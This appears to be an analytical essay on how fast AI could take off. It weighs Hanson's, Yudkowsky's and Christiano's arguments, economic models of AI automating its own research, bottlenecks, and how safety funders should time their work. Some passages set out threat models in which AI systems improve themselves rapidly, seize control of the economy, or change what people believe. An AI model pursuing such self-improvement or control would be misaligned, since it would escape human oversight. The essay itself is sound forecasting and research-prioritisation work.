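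Hanson's own forecast could count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. An economy that doubles every month also doubles within a year, and if the change to that rate takes only a few years, the economy might reach it without first doubling over a four-year period. AI Impacts found two possible precedents in one dataset of past world output. On both occasions, around the start of farming, output doubled in some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano had chosen his threshold partly because he thought no past growth had met it. He accepted that he had been wrong, though he distrusted the numbers, which come from estimates of ancient populations and an assumption about output per person.

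Hanson did not put much weight on the exact pattern. He gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series would not continue roughly as before, which seems about right given so few past changes. A critic of his later writing noted that three past transitions are hardly enough to predict how long the next will take.

Christiano also argues from past technologies, but he looks at how new methods replace old ones. A new method usually starts out worse than the one it will replace and needs work to catch up. In a small field, nobody pays attention to it until it is ahead. In a large field, people invest in it well before then, so observers can watch it catch up and predict roughly when it will overtake the old one. AI is now a large field, so he expected fewer surprises in it.

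A critic in the 2021 discussion replied that whether a field is crowded depends on how narrowly one defines it. Many people may work on AI as a whole while only a handful work on the technique that turns out to matter, just as few people were working on powered aeroplanes when the Wright brothers succeeded. Christiano agreed that such cases occur but thought they account for a small share of progress. His argument is probably right about most technologies, and it supports a low but nonzero probability of a sudden jump by an unknown team.

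### Whether the past is a good guide to AI

Yudkowsky argued that this history does not apply, though he did not dispute most of it. In the 2008 debate, he said that the right way to make a prediction depends on what people know about the problem. Engineers can calculate the path of a moon rocket before anyone has launched one, because they understand each part precisely. Someone planning an ordinary project does better to ask how long similar projects took than to imagine every step, because people are too optimistic about their own plans. But if the underlying causes are new, there are no similar cases, and the best anyone can do is reason about the causes and accept a rough answer. He called this the "weak inside view".

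Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Human engineers produced that trend while thinking at human speed. If minds that ran a million times faster took over the engineering, he argued, progress should speed up, and a graph of the past hundred years would be no reason to doubt it. He declined to say by how much. The argument makes some acceleration likely, but a funder can't use it to determine whether takeoff would last three weeks or three years.

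Yudkowsky also expected a sharp break because an AI could rewrite its own design. Evolution produced animals, but the animals hardly ever changed how evolution works. People invented writing and science without redesigning the human brain. He argued that progress had a roughly constant source in each case, because evolution and the brain stayed almost the same while they produced improvements, and that an AI able to redesign itself would remove that limit. Hanson answered that the theory fits history badly. Farming and industry changed growth about as much as the arrival of humans did, and he saw no comparable change in how people think behind either. He added that a system able to change its own design might not know which changes would help.

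Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue that redesign need not become rapidly harder. Natural selection acted with roughly constant force on our ancestors and did not need exponentially more time for each further gain in intelligence. A reader of a later exchange objected that humans may owe their success mostly to culture. Citing a book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, the reader argued that people surpassed other apes because they pass on knowledge well, without any great improvement in the brain's basic method. If so, human evolution is weaker evidence that a better design gives one system a decisive lead, and somewhat better evidence for Hanson's large community of tool users.

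The blogger Liron Shapira took up the argument about trends in 2023, after Hanson restated his position. He asked readers whether humans would go extinct if someone accidentally dropped a 100-megaton nuclear bomb on New York. The bomb would wreck the world economy in minutes, far faster than any earlier change from one economic era to another. But to judge whether everyone would die, people would work out what an explosion of that size does rather than consult the history of economic eras. Shapira concluded that people can't know whether a trend is relevant until they understand the mechanism, and by then they may not need the trend.

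This is a good objection to relying on growth rates alone, but the comparison makes Shapira's case look stronger than it is, because physicists know what a bomb of a given size does, while nobody knows how much a given AI system would improve itself. In the comments, Hanson complained that Shapira had offered no other basis for estimating speeds and had only appealed to uncertainty. Shapira replied to such doubts that he saw no reason to be more than 90% sure that AI would advance at a survivable pace. That leaves at least a 10% chance that it wouldn't, but his reply gives no basis for that figure.

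History is therefore stronger evidence against a local explosion than against a fast takeoff in general. Projects have often competed with each other, and a lone small project has very rarely outgrown everyone else. The record of growth rates is short and already contains several accelerations, so it gives little reason to rule out another. Saying more about speed requires looking at the mechanism itself.

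### How a software feedback loop changes the speed

The most likely mechanism is a software feedback loop, in which AI systems improve AI software and the improved systems then do more of that research. Economists can describe it with an equation they already use for other kinds of innovation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a version by the economist Charles Jones. They measure software efficiency, A, by how little computing power it takes to train a system of a given ability. If L is the amount of research labour, then

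growth rate of A ∝ L^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to research labour. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.5, it makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, every doubling of software efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

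As long as people do the research, L does not depend on A, and progress slows down unless laboratories keep hiring. Suppose instead that AI does all of it. Software that is twice as efficient then supplies about twice as much research labour on the same chips, so L grows in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software efficiency now takes 2^−(λ−β) times as long as the one before. Everything depends on whether λ is larger than β. If the first doubling takes six months, ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, go as follows:

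| λ−β | First doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 8 days | 20 months |
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| −0.1 | 6 months | 11 months | 84 months |

At 0.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that even an unlimited number of them would take less than 21 months. A real system would reach some physical limit first, but this result explains why people speak of an explosion. At −0.1, progress slows down even though AI does all of the research. In this model, the explosion Good predicted happens only if ideas do not get harder to find too quickly.

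The table also shows why a takeoff can be hard to classify. At 0.5, the first five doublings take about 17 months and the last five take three. Takeoff therefore lasts most of two years if AI reaches roughly human level at the beginning, but is fast, at about three months, if AI reaches that level after five doublings. In the second case, people would have more than a year of quickening progress as a warning, if they recognised it.

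Acceleration isn't necessary for a fast takeoff either. If the first doubling took only two weeks, ten doublings would be over in seven months even if λ−β were −0.1. And if the first doubling took a year, a λ−β just above zero would produce barely noticeable acceleration for years. A funder therefore needs to estimate both λ−β and the pace of progress when AI takes over the research.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the same boundary with a "reproduction number", much like the *k* in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear reactor. AI research crosses the boundary when the feedback becomes strong enough, not at a particular level of intelligence. So AI might pass human level in most areas without setting off an acceleration, or set one off while still behind people in many of them.

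### Whether the loop is strong enough

In practice AI does only part of the research, and nobody knows exactly how much research effort a better system adds. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this. They ask when AI progress would become self-sustaining, which they define as speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the amount of computing power and other outside inputs stay fixed. Their condition is that three quantities multiply to more than 1:

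- The long-run percentage gain in software efficiency from 1% more research effort, which equals λ/β.
- The percentage gain in research effort from a 1% gain in AI capability.
- The percentage gain in capability from a 1% gain in software efficiency.

They set the first at about 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research have each roughly tripled every year. For the last, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's combined scale of many benchmarks. Comparisons across models suggest that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. To sustain an acceleration, those 4.5 points must at least double research effort, or add about 15% per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. If adopting it made Anthropic's research 15% more productive, the company would be at the threshold for a sustained acceleration.

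Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster, and one had found that it slowed them down. In 2026, Anthropic engineers said in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same period.

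There are good reasons to think 9% is too high. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think these engineers very likely did. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2–4% per point. Engineering is also just one part of AI research, and an engineer who writes code four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish.

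But the estimate is an average over 16 points, so the gain per point could have risen along the way. If the first eight points multiplied researchers' productivity by only 1.3 and the last eight multiplied it by another 3.1, the total would still be fourfold, but the recent gain would be about 15% per point, which is at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain to increase as systems improve. They point out that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

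The threshold is uncertain too. It depends on how fast software efficiency has been growing, and the published estimates they collect differ widely. Some cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, while others cover the whole development process. If research inputs triple each year in every case, their formula gives these thresholds:

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | λ/β | Extra research effort needed per ECI point |
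|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pre-training of the largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (pre-training) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5 times (whole process) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times (whole process) | 2.10 | 7% |

Cunningham and colleagues calculated only the 15% threshold. With the highest estimate of software progress, a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But research inputs may be growing faster than they assumed. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems grew 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is more than tripling each year, each unit of it achieves less than the table implies, and the thresholds rise.

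The length of takeoff also depends on which estimate of software efficiency growth is used. Suppose λ is 1, AI does all of the research, and the first doubling takes six months. If software efficiency triples each year, λ−β is 0 and ten doublings take 60 months. If it grows tenfold each year, λ−β is about 0.5 and they take 20 months. Researchers studying the same industry have published both growth rates.

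For these reasons, the comparison of 9% with 15% is weak evidence that the loop falls short at present, and weaker evidence about next year. In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the paper's nine authors, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. AI companies could improve it a great deal by publishing how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and by testing how much productivity rises when staff move to a better model. Existing evaluations measure parts of the loop, as *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* notes, but they don't measure how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later AI development.

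### Bottlenecks

Even a loop that is strong enough at first could weaken. The main dispute is about computing power for experiments. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. If AI supplied ten times as many researchers and the number of chips stayed the same, each researcher could run only a tenth as many experiments. Progress would depend on whether they could make up for this by choosing better experiments or running smaller ones.

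Nobody has settled how far research labour can replace experiments. One attempt to estimate this from past changes in the relative cost of staff and computing power was inconclusive. A laboratory could find out by giving randomly chosen teams more researchers or more chips, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method: asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If managers said twice the researchers would hardly help, that would be good evidence against a software-only takeoff.

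Computing power may also limit progress because some software improvements help only large models. In an extreme case in the paper's appendix, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of software quality and training compute. If both are 10, capability is 100. If software quality rises to 1,000 while compute stays at 10, capability is still 100. AI could then discover better methods but have to wait for new data centres to use them. Some evidence suggests that software improvements do favour large models, but this may be only because researchers expected computing power to keep growing and looked for methods that would suit it. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for and find different methods.

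AI may also improve some parts of its software much more than others. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI finds a way to run one of them with almost none. Efficiency roughly doubles, then stops improving until AI makes progress on the other process. Such short bursts of progress seem likely, since AI is better at tasks where it can check the result quickly, such as making code run faster, than at tasks where a test requires a long training run. Someone watching from outside could easily mistake a burst for the start of a takeoff.

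Acceleration in AI research also might not spread to other abilities. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow skills that improve AI software from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. Gains in the narrow skills could lead to further gains in those skills while broad ability rose much more slowly, for instance because there was too little data on practical work. AI might then improve extraordinarily fast at mathematics and programming but only at an ordinary pace in management or medicine. This would not be a fast takeoff under the definition that requires AI to far exceed people in almost all areas, although a system with superhuman programming skill could still be very dangerous.

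*Lossy self-improvement* argues that the loop is unlikely to run away even if AI becomes central to AI research. It expects friction to grow with scale, so that as a laboratory applies more computing power and AI agents to a problem, a larger share of their effort is wasted or repeated. In retrospect, progress would look closer to linear than exponential. In the equation, this means a low λ. The claim is plausible for large groups of agents, since large groups of people have the same trouble, but so far it is an expectation rather than a measurement.

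Growth in the wider economy can relieve some of the bottlenecks. More capable AI earns more money, which buys more chips and data, and these make AI more capable still. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulated this economic feedback together with the feedback from automating AI research. When AI did all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors, growth in the model became infinite within six years. This doesn't directly support a takeoff of days to months, because people would see several years of rapid change first, and a factory or power station takes time to build however clever its designers are.

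Whitfill and Cunningham conclude that the evidence for any one bottleneck is not overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Both conclusions are reasonable, but several moderate doubts can add up to a large one. If five independent bottlenecks each had a 30% chance of stopping the acceleration, it would have only a 17% chance of getting past all five. Real bottlenecks are related, since extra chips would relieve several at once, so the chance of getting past them all would be higher than a calculation that assumes independence would give.

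### What recent trends add

AI capabilities have risen quickly, but this alone doesn't show that the loop is strong, because companies have also been adding people and chips rapidly. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that if compute grows fourfold and software efficiency threefold each year, the index rises about 16 ECI points a year, 9 from compute and 7 from software. The index could therefore rise quickly without any feedback from AI to AI research. If compute stopped growing, software would have to improve more than twice as fast to keep the index rising at the same rate.

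Faster growth in an index, without faster growth in spending on people and chips, would be better evidence for the loop. So would the same pattern in METR's time horizon, which rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. Both measures have flaws, and both reflect everything that goes into a model. The laboratories' own reports of how much research their systems now do are more direct evidence of the loop, but the laboratories have an interest in the answer.

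In a METR study from August 2025, forecasters considered a related scenario, in which growth in effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) becomes three times as fast by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) gave it 8%. At recent rates, this would fit three years of progress into one, or nearly 50 ECI points. If the acceleration lasted, it would be enough for a fast takeoff or something close to one. These forecasts are more than a year old and predate most of the reported gains in research productivity.

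In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Clark's forecast is about who does the research. AI could do all of it and make progress no faster than before, as the row for λ−β = 0 shows, so someone could consistently accept his 60% and give a fast takeoff a 10% chance.

### Stating a range for each version

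The published probabilities can't simply be averaged, because they belong to different events:

| Event | Source | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One AI suddenly goes from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful | Hanson, 2008 | under 1% |
| The kind of takeoff Yudkowsky imagines | Christiano, 2021 | 10–20% |
| World output doubles in one year before it has doubled in four | Christiano, 2021 | about 30% |
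| Growth in effective compute becomes three times as fast by 2029 | Superforecasters and experts, 2025 | 8% and 20% |

A group can better estimate the probability of a fast takeoff by writing down one version of the scenario at a time, with the conditions it assumes, such as AI reaching human level before 2035 and governments not halting its development. It can then divide that version into parts and give each part a low estimate, a best guess and a high estimate. For example, it might put the chance that AI research becomes self-sustaining at 10%, 25% and 50%, and the chance that AI would then go from human level to far beyond it within months at 10%, 20% and 30%. Multiplying these gives a fast takeoff a probability of 1%, 5% and 15%, leaving aside other routes such as a single great insight. The numbers are only an illustration, but someone whose best guess is 5% could easily have a range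 this wide.

A local explosion is a kind of fast takeoff, so it can't be more probable than a fast takeoff. If the group thinks that one small project would outgrow everyone else in a tenth of fast takeoffs, its best guess for a local explosion is 0.5%. Christiano's version needs its own estimate because it can come true without a fast rise in AI's abilities, for example if businesses are slow to adopt AI and then all adopt it at once.

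The width of the range matters when the group chooses projects. Work aimed at fast takeoff needs 19 times the leverage of work aimed at slower takeoff if the probability is 5%, 99 times if it is 1%, and less than 6 times if it is 15%. Expected value depends on the average of the probabilities the group considers possible, which may differ from its best guess. If the group finds 1%, 5% and 15% equally believable, the average is 7%, and the work needs only about 13 times the leverage. Work that would help only in a local explosion needs 199 times the leverage at the group's best guess.

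Dividing the estimate into parts also makes it easier to revise. If a laboratory showed in a proper trial that each extra ECI point made its research 20% more productive, the group should raise its probability that AI research becomes self-sustaining, but it would have no reason to change its view of whether one small project could outgrow all the others. If the gap between the leading companies widened, the group should raise its probability of a lone leader and could keep its estimate of takeoff speed unchanged.

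## Estimating what early work achieves in each scenario

At a 5% probability, work on fast takeoff needs 19-fold leverage. That is a large advantage, and a group that claims it should be able to explain where it comes from. Cotton-Barratt and Ord offer one explanation in their 2014 post, though simple arithmetic shows how much it depends on guesses. Hanson argues that most of the work should wait.

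### Why early work may count for more in a fast takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that a slow takeoff would probably go better. Better knowledge of the system could make each piece of safety work several times as valuable, and public concern could become as widespread as concern about climate change. Competitors would also have time to catch up with the first developer. Cotton-Barratt and Ord are not sure that having many powerful AI systems is better overall, but they think the outcome would then depend less on any one system failing.

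In a slow takeoff, public concern could multiply the amount of safety work, perhaps hundreds of times, so early research makes more difference in a fast one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that people should try to make takeoff slower, and that safety researchers should meanwhile prepare for a fast one as a hedge.

### Why strategy should not assume a fast takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord limit this conclusion to direct technical work. A researcher looking for a way to check an AI's reasoning can assume a fast takeoff, since an early solution would help most in that scenario. Someone choosing a strategy, such as which kinds of AI to encourage or which laws to support, should not assume one, because strategy can affect how fast the takeoff is.

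Suppose that a fast takeoff has a 5% chance of happening, and that humanity has a 50% chance of a good outcome in a fast takeoff and an 80% chance in a slow one. A policy that cuts the chance of a fast takeoff from 5% to 4% raises the overall chance of a good outcome by 0.3 percentage points. A technical project that raises the chance of a good outcome in a fast takeoff from 50% to 51% adds only 0.05 points overall. A planner who simply assumed a fast takeoff would mistakenly credit the project with a full point and the policy with nothing.

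Cotton-Barratt and Ord's example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. It might be much harder to understand and control than AI with a clearer design, so anyone who assumes a fast takeoff has good reason to oppose neuromorphic AI. But a system that is hard to understand may also be worse at redesigning itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. If a slow takeoff is much safer, people should perhaps prefer it.

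Technical researchers can also affect the speed of takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord warn that people who prepare for self-improving AI by drawing attention to its power may encourage others to build it. A group that does both technical and strategic work may therefore need a different planning assumption for each.

### Calculating the break-even probability

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) turns the argument about early work into a formula for problems whose difficulty is almost unknown. If a problem might take 10 units of work or 10,000, each doubling of the total work has roughly the same chance of being the one that solves it. The chance of success then grows with the logarithm of the total, and the value of the next unit is proportional to 1/*x*, where *x* is all the work, past and future, that people will have done by the time they need the solution.

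Suppose that *x* is 10 units in a fast takeoff and 1,000 in a slow one. The next unit is then worth 1/10 in the fast case and 1/1,000 in the slow case, so it counts 100 times more if takeoff is fast. If *p* is the probability of fast takeoff, work aimed at the two scenarios has equal expected value when

*p* × 1/10 = (1 − *p*) × 1/1,000

This gives *p* = 1/101, or about 1%. At the 5% used in earlier examples, the next unit is worth 0.005 if it goes to fast takeoff and 0.00095 if it goes to slow takeoff, so it is worth about five times as much on fast takeoff.

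But a fast takeoff might be harder to influence. Perhaps its outcome depends mainly on which company is ahead, or nobody has time to apply the research. If work affects outcomes in the fast case only a tenth as much, the 1/10 in the equation becomes 1/100 and the break-even probability rises to 1/11, or about 9%. Someone who gives fast takeoff a 5% chance should then prefer work on slow takeoff by nearly two to one. Nobody has measured how much research affects the outcome in either scenario, so a group could favor either one without making an obvious mistake.

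Each row after the first in this table changes one assumption in the original example:

| Assumption | Advantage of the next unit in a fast takeoff | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units in the fast case, 1,000 in the slow case, logarithmic returns | 100 times | 1% |
| Outcomes in the fast case respond a tenth as much | 10 times | 9% |
| A warning raises the fast total to 100 units | 10 times | 9% |
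| Better-informed later work triples the effective slow total | 300 times | 0.3% |
| Benefits grow with the square root of the total | 10 times | 9% |
| Returns do not diminish | None | 50% |

### What the assumptions do

The hundredfold advantage comes from the two totals, which depend on warning as well as speed. If governments and companies recognised the danger several years before a three-month takeoff, they could do a lot of work in those years. A commenter on *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* makes this point in defence of waiting, arguing that a fast change does not rule out a late effort if people get enough warning and can move resources quickly. People might also ignore a slow takeoff until it was nearly over. A group should therefore estimate how much work others will do before it is too late, not just how many months takeoff will last.

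If returns are logarithmic, an extra unit of work achieves more in a fast takeoff because less work is done in total. This rule fails when part of a problem is known to need a lot of work. A post for the Global Priorities Project gives the example of a task that combines a step of unknown difficulty with a predictable, repetitive part that takes 1,000 units. Increasing the work done from 10 units to 11 would still leave such a task unfinished. If making AI safe is like this, an extra unit in a fast takeoff achieves nothing by itself, and the break-even calculation greatly overstates the value of early work.

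A commenter on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's post raised a similar doubt, asking whether the argument depends on how hopeful one is about each kind of takeoff. The commenter had in mind an S-shaped curve, on which effort achieves little at first, then a lot, then little again. The reply was that the adjustment should be modest, because no argument about the difficulty of the problem is very robust, and that if the curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of effort, the next unit of effort may still achieve more near the start than in the middle. This is a fair answer for someone who knows almost nothing about the difficulty, but it doesn't help a group with a definite reason to think the problem is large.

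*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) uses an S-shaped model to calculate the chance that AGI goes well if funders start with different amounts of money and spend it optimally. The chance was about 9% with a tenth of the $4 billion assumed to be available, 32% with the full amount, and 67% with ten times as much. On average, each dollar added between the first two amounts raised the chance about six times as much as each dollar added between the last two. With strictly logarithmic returns, it would have been ten times as much. The model also includes research and influence that already exist, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a hundredfold difference in money may give early work much less than a hundredfold advantage.

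The basic formula also assumes that work today has no effect on how much work people do later. Cotton-Barratt doubted this and tried the opposite extreme, in which a field grows exponentially and a 1% increase in its past work raises its total work at every future date by 1%. In that case, what extra work achieves depends on how much work the problem has already received, and not on when people need a solution.

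He filled in both models with guesses from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The guesses concerned a different choice, between preparing for AI that arrives within 20 years and AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now. The median guesses were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as later arrival, that present work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive 10 times as much work in total. Multiplying these figures makes work on early arrival about 3.3 times as valuable as work on later arrival. The growth model uses 0.22 for probability and 3 for the ratio of past work, which makes work on early arrival only about 0.66 times as valuable.

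The colleagues' guesses varied widely. In the first model, their lowest guesses combined make work on early arrival about an eighth as valuable as work on later arrival, and their highest make it about 150 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt concluded only that neither kind of work was better by several orders of magnitude, and that early arrival might be getting too little attention. He noted that the result depended considerably on the assumption of logarithmic returns. A group that applies the same method to takeoff speed should expect equally uncertain results.

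### Hanson's case for waiting

The calculation so far compares two uses of a unit of work today, but Hanson prefers to save the work for later. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he agreed that AI would eventually deserve a fair amount of effort, but thought this was probably the wrong time.

Hanson's first reason is that money invested now will pay for more analysis later, as he also argued in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*. In a post for the Global Priorities Project, Ord estimates ordinary returns at a few percent a year after inflation, enough to buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Hanson's second reason is that people usually control systems by knowing their details. Engineers looking for weaknesses in a nuclear plant ask what would happen if a particular pipe burst or strut broke. They need a design to do this, and Hanson knew of almost no cases in which people had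 done it well from an abstract description.

Ord shares much of this worry, although he wants people to work on existential risk. In 2014 he thought that research on a specific risk might easily have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later. An early researcher might choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or do something that others would have done anyway with better tools.

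Hanson also worried that early warnings would make later ones less believable. Enthusiasts have been saying for 50 years that the time for space colonisation has come, so people may not listen when it really does. He thought a hundred cautious experts would do little damage of this kind, but a hundred thousand vocal fans could do a lot. In the example with 10 and 1,000 units, if fast takeoff has a 5% probability and a unit of early work causes enough false alarm to shrink the later effort by even 1%, the expected loss in a slow takeoff outweighs the expected gain in a fast one. A group that plans for fast takeoff therefore has good reason to say clearly that it is preparing for an unlikely event.

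Yet Hanson accepted that a sudden local explosion would justify early work. If AI appears all at once, at a time nobody can predict, and nobody can influence it afterwards, people can only act beforehand. He called this argument "perfectly plausible" given the scenario. If the average wait is 200 years and AI will come in one jump that could happen in any year, there is a half-percent chance of it next year, which he thought was enough to justify doing something. The same average wait means almost no chance of AI next year if it will come through thousands of small steps.

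Hanson therefore accepts the form of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument but disagrees about the numbers that go into it. The example can also include a third option, which is to wait. Suppose that a funder saves a unit, doubles it by investing, and spends it during a slow takeoff on systems that people can examine. The saved unit is then worth 2/1,000 in the slow case and nothing in a fast takeoff that leaves no time to spend it. This raises the break-even probability from about 1% to about 2%, or from 9% to about 17% if outcomes in the fast case respond only a tenth as much. At a probability of 5%, there is still a case for early work unless the fast case is also hard to influence.

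The financial argument depends on having decades to invest. Hanson thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away. Someone who takes the much shorter forecasts of 2026 seriously can't expect to double their money before it arrives, and gains only a few percent by waiting a year. The argument about designs is also weaker now that researchers can study capable systems directly. It still has some force, because the systems that go through a takeoff may differ from today's in important ways.

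Even with more time, growth in savings may not justify saving most of the money. Cook and Corlouer modeled funders who earn a return on unspent money and can spend quickly after a "fire alarm" signals that AGI is near. They concluded that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% if AGI was likely to arrive around 2030 and hard to make safe. They estimated actual spending at no more than 3%. Adding a fire alarm to the model made success 36% more likely if funders could spend a tenth of their money over six months, and 56% more likely if they could spend a fifth over a year. Surprisingly, it also raised the best rate of spending before the alarm. These results depend on Cook and Corlouer's guesses about returns and growth, and the two acknowledge that the model deals poorly with research done by others.

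### Reasons for urgency without a local explosion

Hanson claimed that the local explosion was still the best argument for urgent work on AI risk. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, answered with four further arguments in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, which he had drafted in 2017. They are disjunctive in the sense that any one of them could justify urgency even if the others failed:

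- People may lose their property to AI systems that are far more capable than they are, even if many such systems exist.
- Alignment may make AI more expensive to design and run. If the first human-level systems are not aligned, aligned ones may never be able to compete with them.
- AI systems may gain control of the economy slowly by their own standards but quickly by human ones, leaving little time to fix their values.
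- Superintelligent systems may follow soon after human-level ones and be able to change what people believe and want. People would then need an equally capable AI on their side to protect them.

Dai is right that none of these arguments requires one project to outgrow the rest of the world, but not all of them are reasons to start early. The argument about property shows how a takeoff with many competing systems could end badly, but it doesn't establish when people would have to act to prevent it. The arguments about economic control and persuasion both require events to move quickly, so they support early work mainly in a fast takeoff with several participants. Only the argument about costs gives a clear deadline in a slow takeoff as well. If the systems that people adopt first keep their advantage, researchers need affordable alignment methods before those systems spread, even if takeoff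 then lasts 20 years.

Dai's exchange with Hanson in the comments produced a better objection to waiting. A researcher can't save labour as a funder saves money, because spending this year on another subject doesn't create an extra alignment researcher in ten years' time. Dai thought that funders might gain little by saving too, since clearer warnings would bring in plenty of money and the shortage would be of qualified people. Hanson replied that there is nothing to debate unless somebody can reallocate something, whatever one calls it. This is fair, since a researcher can still choose to do other useful work now, but the claim that resources grow while they wait is true only of money, not of a person's time.

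Dai and others also doubted that a large late effort could replace a long early one. A defender of waiting in the thread argued that progress on a problem depends mostly on the total resources used, however long the work takes. Others replied that 50 mediocre physicists could not have done Einstein's work on general relativity, and that 50 Einsteins would not have done it 50 times as fast. Dai thought that some approaches to alignment depend on philosophical problems that could take a century to solve. A ten-year warning would be far too short for those problems. Hanson doubted that solving them would help much, and expected people to learn more from working on actual systems.

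One commenter estimated from experience of software projects that output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. With base-10 logarithms, 10 people working for 20 years produce 20 units, while 1,000 people working for two years produce only 6. The commenter made an exception for problems that need a single breakthrough that a small team could make. Many separate teams can each attempt such a problem, and the chance of success rises roughly with the number of teams.

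If research is this hard to speed up, early work is valuable, but the case for aiming it at fast takeoff is much weaker. With 20 units of early work and 6 units of later work in a two-year takeoff, the total is 26 units in the slow case and 20 in the fast case. By the logarithmic rule, the next unit counts only 1.3 times as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, and the break-even probability is about 43%. A group that claims a late effort would be nearly useless can't consistently claim that a large late effort makes early work on slow takeoff redundant.

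Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid the conflict by holding that the quantity of later work would probably outweigh the benefits of doing research in sequence. They add that a slow takeoff would also leave time for sequential research. Ord was unsure how far in advance such research has to start, and noted that examples from business seemed to involve a couple of years at most. A group that wants to rely on the hundredfold advantage should be able to explain why many people could solve its own problem quickly.

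### Building a field before people need it

The interviewers at AI Impacts also suggested to Hanson that even if AI is far away, people can train researchers and build up knowledge now, and that some of the problems they study will probably resemble the later ones. Hanson replied by asking them to imagine people in the year 1000 setting up a field to study nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought it made sense to build a field only shortly before using it.

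This is a good objection to building a field centuries early, but whether it applies now depends on when AI will arrive. If a field takes 15 years to build, someone who begins today is far too early if AI is 150 years away, but already late if it is ten years away. Hanson said that the time it takes to build the field should roughly match the time until people need it. In 2019 he thought that a dozen people might be enough to keep track of the problem and perhaps a hundred to think about it in general terms. He also suggested a tracking system that would show when to expand. On the forecasts of 2026, his rule favours expansion, at least for people who think those forecasts have a reasonable chance of being right.

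Ord gave field-building more credit than direct research. He thought an early hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later. People with general skills, money or political influence can also turn to whichever problem proves important, so they lose less than specialists if the original plan was mistaken. He still wanted some early research, partly to find out which risks were credible and partly because a movement without concrete results would struggle to keep its members.

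Whether this favours fast or slow takeoff depends on when the hundred hours arrive. If they arrive during a slow takeoff, they add 100 units to a total of 1,000. An hour of recruitment then adds a tenth to the total, as an hour of direct research does in a fast takeoff, where the total is only 10 units, so preparing for a fast takeoff no longer has an advantage. If the new people do their work before takeoff begins, they add to the total in both cases, and recruitment, like research, helps far more in a fast takeoff. A university course that takes eight years to produce researchers is a poor way to prepare for a fast takeoff next year, but it could be an excellent way to prepare for one in 2040.

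The hundred hours must also be hours that would not have been worked otherwise. A slow takeoff would attract many people without any recruitment, including some who had been recruited early. The strongest case for building a field early is therefore that it would make the people who join later more effective, for instance by providing experienced supervisors and a list of approaches that have already failed.

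### Timelines and leverage

Forethought is an organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI. Its rough research note from January, *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), compares leverage across short, medium and long timelines, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045 respectively. These timelines describe when the automation happens, and the takeoff after it could still be fast or slow.

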